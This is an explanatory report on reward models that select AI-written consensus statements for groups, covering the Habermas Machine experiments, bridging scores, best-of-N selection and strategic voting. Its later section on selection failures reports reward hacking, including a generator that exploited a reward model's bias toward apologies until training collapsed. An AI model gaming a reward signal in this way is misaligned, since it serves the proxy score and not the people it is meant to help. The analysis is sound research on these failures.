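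These rules can disagree with Community Notes. Suppose 65% of each group supports statement B, while everyone in group 1 but only 40% of group 2 supports statement D. If the groups are at equal distances from zero and there are no penalties, the note term depends on the average of the two rates, so D wins by 70% to 65%. B wins narrowly under the Polis product, by 0.42 to 0.40, and under the Remesh minimum, by 65% to 40%. A developer who trains a reward model on bridging scores therefore decides, by choosing the scoring rule, how much high support in one group can make up for low support in another.

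The choice of groups matters just as much. If the software had divided the same participants in a way unrelated to this issue, A would have 76% support in each group and B 65%. A's product would be 0.58 and B's 0.42, reversing the ranking even though no votes had changed. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the measure can vary significantly with the groups, so the clustering method needs to be chosen carefully. The number of groups also affects the product. With 65% support in each of five groups, B would score only 0.12, so a reward model trained on these products from several consultations would need some correction for the number of groups.

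### Learning from judgements about a whole group

Human judges can also supply the group-level label by looking at a group's preferences and rating an outcome for the group as a whole. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained models on such judgements to recommend restaurants to groups.

Their training data came from an earlier study in which 288 people each judged four invented situations, each showing a group's restaurant ratings and a recommendation for the group. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the recommendation was fair to everyone, whether the members would be satisfied, and whether they would agree on it. This gave 1,152 sets of judgements, of which 890 went into training. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote several short justifications for each set of human scores, which expanded the training data to 5,318 examples.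 The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller language models, from the Llama and OLMo families, to produce a justification and a score.

The fine-tuned OLMo model came closest to the human distribution of scores. Its scores would have to move by an average of 0.68 to 0.82 points, depending on the question, to match that distribution, compared with 0.88 to 1.16 points without fine-tuning. But this measure compares only the overall mix of scores, so a model could do just as well while assigning those scores to the wrong groups.

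The new user study, with 284 people, is a better test. The researchers invented 16 groups of five, including groups with similar tastes, groups with one dissenter and groups split into two blocs. Six aggregation rules each produced a recommendation, and OLMo scored every recommendation five times. The system returned the recommendation with the highest average score across fairness, satisfaction and consensus. Each participant saw recommendations from only one of the six rules, or only those OLMo had picked, and answered the same three questions on a scale from −3 to 3.

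| How the recommendation was chosen | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo picks among the six rules | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Members choose in turn | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highest sum of ratings | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Highest minimum rating | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

OLMo's picks came first for fairness and consensus. According to the abstract, they also came first for satisfaction, but in the results they came second, just behind the rule under which members take turns. The leading methods' scores were close relative to the standard deviation of individual answers, which was about 1.6. Across all the groups, the differences between the seven methods passed the corrected significance threshold only for consensus. The advantage was clearer in groups split into two blocs, where OLMo's picks significantly beat the highest-sum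 rule on both fairness and consensus. It seems plausible that a model helps most when no single rule works well for every group.

Unlike a bridging score for a whole population, this model can work for a new group of five because its input includes the members' ratings, though those ratings must already exist. The model learned what outsiders expect a group to feel, since the groups' members were fictitious and the people who judged fairness or consensus were not part of the groups. A version for consensus statements would need real members to report whether they accepted the result, and could take their written opinions as input instead of their ratings.

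### Large populations and groups of five

Bridging scores are most attractive for large populations because each person needs to rate only a few texts. By October 2024, Community Notes had collected more than 78 million ratings of about 1.28 million notes, far more than any project could gather by having small groups write opinions and rate drafts together.

But the score covers only the divisions that appear in the ratings. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of each camp and rejects a statement that everybody else supports. Both camps then show 95% support, and the Polis product is 0.90. A single left–right scale cannot represent this minority's objection, so the model treats it as random error. More viewpoint factors or finer clusters could help, but only if enough members of the minority have rated enough texts for the model to detect their shared pattern.

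A population's main division may also be irrelevant to a particular group. If all five members of a group come from camp 1, statement A would probably suit them much better than B, since 90% of their camp supports A and 65% supports B. The bridging score is still higher for B, because it accounts for a camp that has no members in the group.

The developers could adapt the method by estimating the five members' own viewpoints. If each member rated some statements that the larger population had already rated, the developers could place them on the existing scale. With a network that predicts the note term and the note's viewpoint from its text, they could then use the Community Notes equation to predict each member's reaction to a new draft, and combine the predictions with any aggregation rule. This would make the system a personalised predictor again, and the members would have to supply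 ratings before it could help them. Twitter required at least ten ratings from each rater, which is a lot of work for people who could state their views on speed limits in a few sentences. The ratings would also have to concern similar questions, because a viewpoint estimated from ratings of corrections to political posts may not explain why five neighbours disagree over the speed limit on their road.

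## Tests with real groups and what the reward model contributed

In both DeepMind projects, real groups rated the statements the system had written for them and generally liked them. These ratings alone don't show that the reward model helped, because the researchers had also trained the generator, and participants in the 2024 experiments wrote critiques and voted. Some groups might also have moved closer together just by thinking about a question for 15 minutes. Each experiment tests only the difference between the two conditions it compares.

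| Comparison | What differs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 drafts against one draft (2022) | Selection | Reward model and aggregation rule |
| One fine-tuned draft against one prompted draft (2022) | Fine-tuning | Generator |
| Machine's statement against a human mediator's (2024) | The whole method of writing | Generator and selection together |
| Revisions with and without critiques (2024) | The critiques | One stage of deliberation |
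| Group statements against other people's opinions (2024) | Nearly everything | The whole procedure |
| Small reward model against Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | The predictor | Accuracy of predicted rankings |

### One draft against the best of sixteen

In the main evaluation by Bakker and colleagues, participants rated eight statements on each question, two from each of four systems. The zero-shot system was the original Chinchilla, with a prompt about a citizens' jury reaching a consensus. The few-shot system added three worked examples to the prompt. The third system returned a single draft from the fine-tuned generator. The fourth, the full system, took 16 drafts from the same generator and returned the one with the highest mean predicted agreement. Because the last two systems share a generator, the difference between their ratings measures what the reward model and the utilitarian rule contributed.

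The evaluation had 530 participants in groups of five for questions on familiar topics, and 267 in groups of four for questions on held-out topics. The researchers analysed the agreement ratings with an ordinal logistic regression, which in simplified form is

log-odds(rating above k) = participant's baseline + question's baseline + β − c(k)

Here k is any point on the seven-point scale, c(k) is the cut-off that the regression estimates for that point, and β is the effect of switching from one system to another. The cut-offs can be unevenly spaced, so the step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 6 to 7. Switching systems multiplies the odds of a rating above k by exp(β) for every k, so β isn't a number of scale points.

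A coefficient of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 1.13. A participant with an even chance of rating one draft "agree" or higher would have a 53% chance of doing so for the selected draft. The table gives the same conversion for each step between the four systems.

| Step | β, familiar topics | 50% becomes | β, held-out topics | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add examples to the prompt | 0.05 | 51% | 0.17 | 54% |
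| Fine-tune the generator | 0.40 | 60% | 0.35 | 59% |
| Select the best of 16 drafts | 0.12 | 53% | 0.26 | 56% |

The effect of the first step could be due to chance on both sets of questions. Fine-tuning contributed about three times as much as selection on familiar topics and about a third more on held-out ones. The evidence that selection helps more on unfamiliar topics, where the generator's output is less certain, is thin. The standard errors imply 95% intervals for selection's contribution of roughly 0.03 to 0.21 on familiar topics and 0.12 to 0.40 on held-out ones. These intervals overlap, and the groups also differed in size.

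The two steps aren't completely separate either. The researchers fine-tuned the generator on 3,880 statements, 2,355 of which came from the second round of data collection, when the reward model was already choosing which drafts participants saw. Part of the 0.40 may therefore be an indirect effect of the reward model.

Counting groups instead of individual ratings gives similar results. The full system's statements had higher mean agreement than those of the prompted systems more than 70% of the time. Bakker and colleagues describe its advantage over a single fine-tuned draft as similar to the 59.4% win rate of their large system over the small one. The minimum rating also rose, although the system selected statements for the mean rating.

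### Support from everyone in a divided group

The reward model seems to matter more when the measure is unanimous support. About half the groups in the familiar-topic evaluation started with at least one member on each side of the proposal. For these groups, Bakker and colleagues calculated how often a system's statement was less divisive than the proposal, and how often every member at least somewhat agreed with it.

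| System | Statements less divisive than the proposal | Rounds with unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Few-shot | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| One fine-tuned draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Best of 16 drafts | 65.6% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning had the largest effect on ratings but did not increase the rate of unanimity. Selection by the reward model raised that rate by nearly nine percentage points. This is consistent with how the generator was trained, since the researchers chose its training examples for quality and deliberately ignored agreement. Finding a paragraph that dissenters could accept was left to the reward model.

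The nine-point difference is uncertain. The 95% intervals are 35.4% to 46.2% with selection and 26.8% to 36.9% without it, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference. In about 59% of divided rounds, even the full system wrote nothing that everyone supported.

The smoking discussion described earlier is one of those failures, but it also shows what selection does. The full system returned the statement supporting a ban in public places but not at home, while the single fine-tuned draft was the one about homes with children. All four participants rated the selected statement at least a point higher than the draft, and its mean rating was 5.5, compared with 4 for the draft. Participant 3, who wanted a ban everywhere, rated the draft 2 and the selected statement 3, and so still disagreed. A reward model can only choose among the statements the generator produces, and none of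 the four in that example won over both participant 3 and the others.

Some simple arithmetic shows what limits the benefit. Suppose the group's true mean rating varies between drafts with standard deviation s, the predicted mean has a correlation of ρ with the true one, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gain from choosing the best of 16 by prediction instead of taking one at random is then

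gain ≈ 1.77 × ρ × s

where 1.77 is the average value of the highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution. If s is half a point and ρ is 0.3, the gain is about a quarter of a point. A perfect predictor would gain nearly 0.9. Drafting more statements helps much less than predicting better, since the multiplier is already 1.03 for four drafts and only 2.07 for 32. The 2022 paper reports pairwise accuracy but neither ρ nor s, so the formula can't say whether weak predictions or similar drafts kept the coefficient down to 0.12.

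### The exclusion test

A statement can get high ratings for being sensible and well written, even if it has no particular connection to the group. The full system's statements got more "excellent quality" ratings than the single drafts, so the reward model may have contributed partly by picking better writing.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether each statement reflected its own group by using statements that the system had written from only three or four of a group's five opinions. For each one, they compared the median agreement rating of the members whose opinions were included with that of the members whose opinions were left out.

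Members whose opinions were left out of a statement rated their agreement with it 0.47 points lower on average (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, with an interval that includes zero. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.0036). Lower agreement without a clear drop in quality ratings is what one would expect if the system was using the members' actual opinions.

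This is good evidence about the system but weak evidence about the reward model, because the generator never saw the excluded opinion, and that alone could produce the whole gap without any selection by the reward model. Bakker and colleagues report the test only for the full system. Repeating the calculation on single drafts would show whether selection made the statements fit their groups more closely or just made them better in general.

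In a separate experiment, participants in groups of four rated three of the full system's statements alongside the opinions of the other three members. On average, participants rated the statements higher than the opinions 78% of the time on familiar topics and 76% on held-out ones. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% and 59.5% of the time, respectively. Nobody had written the opinions to win over the group, however, so they were fairly easy to beat.

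### Human mediators

The 2024 experiments were a harder test because they compared the Habermas Machine with people who were also trying to write consensus statements. Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediator read the other members' opinions and wrote a group statement, and the Habermas Machine wrote one from the same opinions. The members then rated and ranked the two statements. Members did not write critiques in this experiment.

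The members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly (a coefficient of 0.31, or odds 1.36 times as high) and rated their quality higher (0.43, or odds 1.54 times as high). The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediator's 105, but members still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

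According to the article, the mediators were trained to write effective group statements, although *Habermas Machine*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, calls them untrained. They were also promised a bonus for each statement their group preferred, which could raise their base pay by about half. But they were ordinary participants, and a professional mediator might well have won.

Another 155 people, who weren't in the groups, also judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority's perspective than the mediator's. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view. A group's preference for the machine's statement therefore doesn't imply that it was more even-handed than the mediator's.

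The comparison also doesn't isolate the reward model's effect. The machine wrote 16 drafts and held a simulated election among them, whereas the mediator submitted one text. If selection added as much here as in 2022, between 0.12 and 0.26, a single draft from the machine would have led the mediators by 0.05 to 0.19 instead of 0.31. This estimate is rough because the two projects had different generators, reward models and participants, but it suggests that selection could account for a large part of the machine's lead.

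### Removing the simulated election

Tessler and colleagues tested the reward model's contribution more directly with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system at a time. It used three further cohorts with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds of deliberation. *Habermas Machine* lists the four versions in one such session:

- the fine-tuned generator with the simulated election
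- the fine-tuned generator without it
- the original Chinchilla with the simulated election
- the original Chinchilla without it.

This is a better design than the 2022 one, which tried selection only on the fine-tuned generator. With all four combinations, researchers can also test whether a reward model can make up for a poor generator or needs good drafts to choose from.

The main article leaves the effect sizes to its supplement and gives no figure comparable with the 0.12 and 0.26. The team later described the simulated election as the component "most responsible" for high endorsement. In 2022, fine-tuning had mattered more for ratings, although selection had mattered more for unanimity. By the later study, the reward model learned from rankings and was also trained to predict whether people would rate a statement's quality highly, which may have pushed its scores towards well-written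 drafts. Either change could have made selection more valuable, as could training data from more people (2,473 participants against 1,524). However, "most responsible" is a verbal summary, and it covers the reward model and the voting rule together.

The example session, on compulsory voting, shows how the benefit can vary within a single discussion. In the first round, participants chose the full system's statement, which proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, a compromise none of them had suggested. After the critiques, they chose a statement from the fine-tuned generator without the simulated election. By then the candidates were all close to the previous winner and differed only in small details, so s in the earlier formula was small and any selector had little to gain. This is only one session, so it doesn't establish the average benefit.

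### The test against Gemini 1.5 Pro

The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024, is the cleanest test of the predictor because it involves no new statements. The researchers compared how well the two models predicted rankings that participants had already made. According to *Habermas Machine*, they gave Gemini the question and a participant's opinion and obtained its rankings in two ways. They ordered the statements by the average log-probability Gemini assigned to their words, and they separately showed Gemini all the statements and asked it to rank them.

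The researchers scored the predictions for individuals and for whole groups, using the predicted rankings to simulate an election for each group. In every case, Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. The group result matters most for choosing a statement, because errors about individuals might have cancelled out in the vote, but evidently they didn't cancel out enough.

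Tessler and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a larger model would improve the system further, which seems likely, although they didn't fine-tune one in this test. The test also didn't measure how much lower endorsement would have been if Gemini had selected the statements. Two predictors with different accuracy may often pick the same draft, or drafts that the group likes equally.

### Critiques and revised statements

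At the end of each round, participants chose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. They preferred the revision 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three cohorts. People may favour whatever they see last, or whatever they have worked on, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but a version of the system that hadn't received them produced some of the statements that followed. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length.

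This shows that the content of the critiques improved the statements. But the generator used the critiques to write revisions, and the reward model used them, together with the original opinions, to predict rankings. The experiment removed the critiques from both, so it can't show which part benefited. If the critiques helped the generator write better drafts, the revisions could have improved even with a reward model that ignored the critiques.

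### Groups that became less divided

Before and after the deliberation, participants rated their agreement with the bare proposal for each question. Tessler and colleagues used these ratings to calculate the group agreement index, the share of members who agree minus the share who disagree, with the majority's side counted as positive. The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 percentage points in the three cohorts. If one person in a group of five moves from a minority of two to the majority, the index rises by 40 points, from 20 to 60. An average rise of eight points therefore equals one such move in every five rounds.

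The share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar increases in the other two. The 38.6% and the 40.8% from 2022 measure different things. The 2022 figure is the share of initially divided groups whose members all supported a written statement. The 2024 figure is the share of groups, including those united from the start, whose members all took the same side on the policy itself. A group can support a statement unanimously while remaining split on the policy, for instance if the statement says that both sides have a point and calls for a trial.

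Participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60.3%. Even so, in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Many seem to have found that the group's wording suited them without feeling that they had compromised.

To test whether reading other people's views is enough to bring a group together, the researchers had 372 people in 75 more groups rate each other's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change. Agreement rose in the main cohorts, and the difference between the two was significant.

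These groups went without critiques as well as mediation. Writing a critique makes a person engage with someone else's position, and that might change minds by itself. The experiment with human mediators partly addresses this. It had no critiques either, but an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This suggests that a good common statement is enough to bring people's views closer, whoever writes it. Tessler and colleagues similarly conclude that convergence may come from the process of mediation rather than from anything special about the AI.

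If so, the reward model contributed to convergence at most indirectly, by helping to find a statement people liked. Even that is hard to establish from these cohorts, because the researchers also used them for the ablation. In the session on compulsory voting, the final group statement came from a version of the system without the simulated election. Participants also chose each winner by ranking the candidates, so a real election followed any simulated one, and the fall in division resulted from the whole procedure.

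### How much weight the minority got

About 77% of rounds in the three cohorts (803 of 1,047) began with some disagreement about the proposal. To test whether the statements in these rounds simply sided with the majority, Tessler and colleagues measured the position of each text with an embedding model.

They embedded two sentences for every question, one agreeing with the proposal and one disagreeing, and drew a line between the two embeddings. The position of any other text is the point on this line closest to its embedding. They then modelled a group statement's position as a weighted average of the positions of the members' opinions, and added up the weights on the minority's opinions. For example, if the majority's opinions were all at 0 and the minority's all at 1, a statement at 0.3 would give the minority a weight of 0.3.

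Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement tends to please the majority, the minority then criticizes it, and the revision takes those criticisms into account.

This is encouraging, particularly because the Schulze vote gives a minority no special protection. But the measure is about a statement's wording, not how satisfied people are with it. The positions of participants' own opinions in the embedding correlated at 0.64 with their ratings of the proposal, so position accounts for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. If a statement moves a third of the way towards a minority, the weight is 0.33 whether the minority's members are satisfied or see the move as a token gesture.

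People's positions also moved more towards the majority than away from it. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and minorities grew in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements shifted further towards the majority, and found no relationship. Exposure to such statements probably didn't cause the shift, but people still moved towards the majority overall while the minority's share of the text increased.

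The minority weight also results from the whole procedure. The critiques supply the objections, the generator writes them into the drafts, and the simulated election picks a winner. The article doesn't compare minority weights with and without the election, although the ablation sessions should contain the statements needed to do so. The comparison would be useful because a majoritarian vote over predicted rankings could easily discard the drafts with the biggest concessions to the minority.

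### A representative sample

Tessler and colleagues held their virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. They heard no expert testimony, which a normal citizens' assembly would include.

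The main results held up. Participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the earlier cohorts had, preferred the revised statements, and ended up less divided. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
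|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't move at all.

These shifts could mean that people converge on a position when they think it through, or that the language model pushes everyone in the same direction. The researchers tested the second possibility by checking whether groups whose statements leaned in favour of a proposal also moved towards agreeing with it. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and with so few groups a modest effect would be easy to miss. No comparison group in the assembly used a different mediator or a Habermas Machine without its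 reward model. The assembly therefore extends the evidence for the procedure to a broader population, but it doesn't show what selection by the reward model contributed.

### Tests with newer models

Current language models write much better drafts than Chinchilla did. Human ratings are needed to show whether a trained selector would still improve on those drafts, but the newer tests have relied on language models as judges.

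An appendix to *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* varies the number of candidates in a version of the Habermas Machine procedure. Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, wrote the statements, and the researchers measured worst-case perplexity, where lower is better. Selecting from more candidates did not improve the average over using a single candidate, which involves no selection. The average went from 15.54 with one candidate to 15.55 with 50 when Gemma did the scoring, and from 12.20 to 12.82 when a Llama model did. Ordinary best-of-N selection scored better for every number of candidates.

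A selector that gains nothing from 50 drafts has a ρ of about zero for whatever the test measures. That may be due more to the measure than to the selector. Perplexity doesn't measure endorsement, and the Schulze vote gives no special weight to the least satisfied member, whose score is the only one that counts here. The result is a reason not to assume that a simulated election always helps, but it doesn't contradict the human ratings from 2022.

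In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents deliberate on behalf of people, each working from a profile and an opinion. The researchers took the agents' profiles and opinions from ten deliberations on the live system and used several methods to write consensus statements from them. A more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the statements and also did the ranking, so a prompted model replaced the trained reward model.

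For each agent, a language model judged whether a method's statement represented that agent better than a statement written in a single attempt. The model made each comparison twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted only the agents for which it gave the same answer both times. Each statement was also rated separately for how specific it was, from pure principle to drafted policy, which is useful because vague statements are easy to agree with.

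The researchers had first used GPT-5.4 mini as the only judge, with a mixture of GPT and Gemini models writing the statements. Win rates varied considerably depending on which model had written which side of the comparison, so the researchers switched to two judges and a single writer to remove this bias. If the choice of writer can change the results that much, the effect of selection would be hard to detect with a language model as judge, since it was modest even with hundreds of human raters.

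A better generator could make a trained selector either more or less useful. If a current model reliably writes 16 good but very similar drafts, s is small and no selector can improve the result much. If it can be prompted to try 16 different compromises, s is larger and accurate prediction helps more than it did with Chinchilla. To be useful, the selector must also predict people's reactions better than the generator can when asked. In 2024, the small reward model predicted them better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

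## What goes wrong when statements are selected for predicted agreement

Even a good reward model will usually overstate how much a group agrees with the statement it selects. Suppose the group's true agreement varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the model's prediction errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point. Both are normally distributed and independent of each other. The predicted score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41 points. The highest predicted score among 16 drafts will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.5 points. The group's true agreement with that draft will average only about 1.25 points above the mean.

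Error supplies the other 1.25 points. A draft can come first because the group likes it or because the model overrates it, and the winner has usually benefited from both. On average, the real share of the winner's lead is

variance of true agreement / (variance of true agreement + variance of error)

which is one half here. With errors twice as large, the winner would look almost 4 points better than average but would really be only 0.8 points better. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates what the item is worth.

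Averaging predictions across a group cancels some of the error. If the model's errors for five members are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45. But if the model overrates a statement for everybody, perhaps because the statement is long, averaging doesn't reduce that error.

### When more selection makes the result worse

A selected draft can be overrated and still be a good choice. In the example above, the selected draft is better than one picked at random, which would be average. Choosing among 1,000 drafts would increase both the selected draft's true lead over the average and the overstatement of its score to about 2.3 points each.

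Selection does harm when the model greatly overestimates agreement with some drafts. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a phrase that always gets the top predicted score, but the group's true agreement with these drafts is 2 points below average. The other drafts are the same as before.

| Number of drafts | Chance that a misleading draft wins | Average true agreement with the winner |
|---|---|---|
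| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.62 |

In this example, choosing from 16 drafts is no better than choosing from eight, and choosing from 100 is worse than not selecting. Khalaf and colleagues prove, under fairly general conditions, that the true quality of the selected text changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows. Their theorem allows a steady rise, as in the example with only normal errors, although they call a rise and then a fall inevitable. Their method for finding the best number of candidates requires some texts with both predicted and true scores. For consensus statements, the true scores are ratings from real group members.

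*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N selection got worse beyond just 16 candidates. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree. Both DeepMind systems use 16 candidates, but their limit may be different because their data and task are different. Bakker and colleagues found that real groups preferred the best of 16 drafts to a single draft, but they didn't test whether 8 drafts would have done as well or 64 would have done better.

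A personalised model may tolerate more selection. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a ranker trained to pick the text closest to what a particular user had written. With 64 candidates, the ranker beat four general reward models on all nine datasets. It improved as candidates were added, while the general models tended to get worse. On four datasets, though, its gains levelled off at 16 to 32 candidates. The paper measured overlap with the user's own text, so the result is weak evidence of whether users would endorse the text selected for them.

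### Why reinforcement learning can widen the gap

Best-of-16 selection can make any text at most 16 times as likely to appear, because it must first turn up among 16 ordinary drafts. If a misleading phrase occurs in one draft in a million, a group will almost never see it. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. It trains the generator to produce whatever scores well, so a rare phrase can end up in nearly every draft unless the penalty for drifting from the original model prevents it.

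*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The generator exploited this so persistently that training collapsed. The equivalent in consensus statements might be a sentence acknowledging that people hold different views, since many good statements contain one and it is easy to add.

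The reward model also becomes less reliable as the generator changes, because it scores texts that are less and less like its training examples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that this mismatch already arises when the training responses come from outdated models. A developer who trained a reward model on the public Habermas Machine data and used it to select drafts from a 2026 model would face this problem even without reinforcement learning. Bakker and colleagues reduced it by collecting new ratings after improving the generator.

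Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that this reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it, and proposes pessimistic scoring, which lowers a candidate's score when there is doubt about it. The simplest protection for a consensus system is to use predicted scores only to decide which statements to show people, and to report the agreement those people actually express.

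*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every text correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection, though not for reinforcement learning. Perfectly predicting group agreement would therefore remove selection error from systems like DeepMind's. But a group can agree on an empty or false statement, and a perfect predictor would select it.

### Statements too vague to reject

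Suppose five people would all give a 6 to "Roads should be safe for everyone who uses them", but would rate "The speed limit outside schools should be 20 mph" 7, 7, 6, 5 and 3. The first statement has the higher mean (6 to 5.6), the higher minimum (6 to 3) and the larger share of people agreeing (100% to 80%), but it doesn't help the council decide what to do.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, observes that diverse groups usually agree more easily on abstract or bland statements than on specific ones. The researchers warn that selecting for agreement may therefore make it harder to find common ground concrete enough for, say, a peace agreement. They suggest combining a bridging score with an automated measure of concreteness.

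*Agora* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality independently of its support. A language model scores each statement from 0 to 100 on clarity, coherence, use of evidence, specificity and acknowledgement of uncertainty. The rubric gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality.

A developer who adds a concreteness score to predicted agreement must decide how much agreement to give up for concreteness. If the 20 mph statement scores 0.8 for concreteness and the other road statement scores 0.1, and the developer adds w times that score to each mean rating, the 20 mph statement ranks higher once w exceeds about 0.57. Rating data cannot establish the right weight. The developer could instead discard drafts that do not answer the question put to the group, then choose the most widely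 acceptable of the rest.

Boehmer and colleagues deal with vagueness when the statement is written. They instruct the model to give a short, strong opinion with a single clear stance and a very high level of detail, and not to list several viewpoints. They also set a minimum length of eight or ten words, depending on the dataset. This suits a slate, where each statement represents people with similar views. When a divided group gets only one statement, a strong stance may lose the support of people the statement is meant to include.

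Vagueness doesn't seem to have been the main problem in the 2024 study's small groups, since outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than the human mediators'. But this result doesn't compare selected drafts with rejected ones, so it doesn't show whether selection made the statements vaguer. The machine's designers have since warned that maximising endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. That seems likely, because each additional person might object to a specific proposal.

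### Longer and more polished text

Length affected both rankings and ratings in the 2024 experiments, and the machine's statements were about 20% longer than the human mediators', even though Tessler and colleagues had refined their methods for encouraging mediators to write more. In the main article, they report that the machine's lead in endorsement remained after they controlled for length, but they don't report the same for the 56% to 44% result in the rankings.

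This is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the endorsements, but it doesn't show that the reward model's scores were unaffected by length, because the model was trained on rankings that length had affected. Controlling for word count also can't remove the effect of a confident tone or a well-constructed argument.

A longer statement may deserve a higher score, since 20 more words can be enough to mention a second person's concern and give that person good reason to prefer it. To separate this from the effect of padding, a developer could lengthen some statements without adding content, then compare the change in predicted scores with the change in real ratings. If only the predicted scores rise, the reward model is wrong. If the ratings rise too, the model is predicting people's preferences correctly, and the developer has to decide whether to reward padding.

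Bakker and colleagues also worry that people may treat quality as a proxy for agreement. Participants who write confidently could then gain more influence over the result, which might worsen existing inequalities between social groups. The researchers' exclusion test shows that participants could tell agreement and quality apart, but it doesn't show that confident writers had no extra influence.

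### False statements that everyone accepts

Suppose all five members of a group believe the speed limit outside their local school is 40 mph, when it is actually 30. They all endorse a statement calling on the council to reduce it to 30. The reward model predicted their agreement perfectly, even though the statement asks for a limit that is already in place.

Neither DeepMind system checks facts. Bakker and colleagues reviewed their system's statements by hand and found them broadly accurate, but they warn that it could produce false or misleading ones. Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed or harmful opinions may lead to an ill-informed or harmful group statement. They add that other democratic processes share this weakness, and that citizens' assemblies reduce it by hearing from experts.

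The comparison is fair up to a point. People who talk to each other can also share a mistake, but one member who knows the real speed limit can correct the other four immediately. In the Habermas Machine, that member has to put the correction in an opinion or critique, and the others see it only if it gets into a group statement. The virtual citizens' assembly had no expert testimony, so the experiments didn't test the remedy the researchers recommend.

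The designers have since suggested giving participants an AI assistant that draws on vetted information, or letting them add notes to one another's factual claims as Community Notes contributors do. They also recognise that whoever selects the information could steer the outcome. Agreement ratings can't replace the assistant or the notes, because people who share a mistake will rate a statement based on it as highly as a true one.

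### Participants who exaggerate

A participant who knows how the system works might write a more extreme opinion than they hold. Suppose an aggregation rule adds up five people's scores for statements S and T. Four of them give S a total of 18 and T a total of 20. The fifth person's sincere scores are 5 for S and 4 for T, so T wins by 24 to 23. If that person can change the scores to 7 and 1 by exaggerating, S wins by 25 to 21.

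Voting by rankings prevents this trick, since the fifth member ranks S above T either way, but it doesn't prevent strategic voting in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules that always give the same result for the same ballots and allow any of at least three options to win. Under any such rule, unless one voter dictates the result, a voter can gain in some situations by submitting a false ranking.

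The Schulze method is no exception. In the earlier election with nine voters, four ranked the statements S, T, U, three ranked them T, U, S, and two ranked them U, S, T. S won. If the three voters who prefer T falsely put U first, U beats both S and T by 5 to 4 and wins the election. All three prefer U to S, so they gain by lying. This example needs three voters to lie, but the theorem guarantees other cases in which one is enough.

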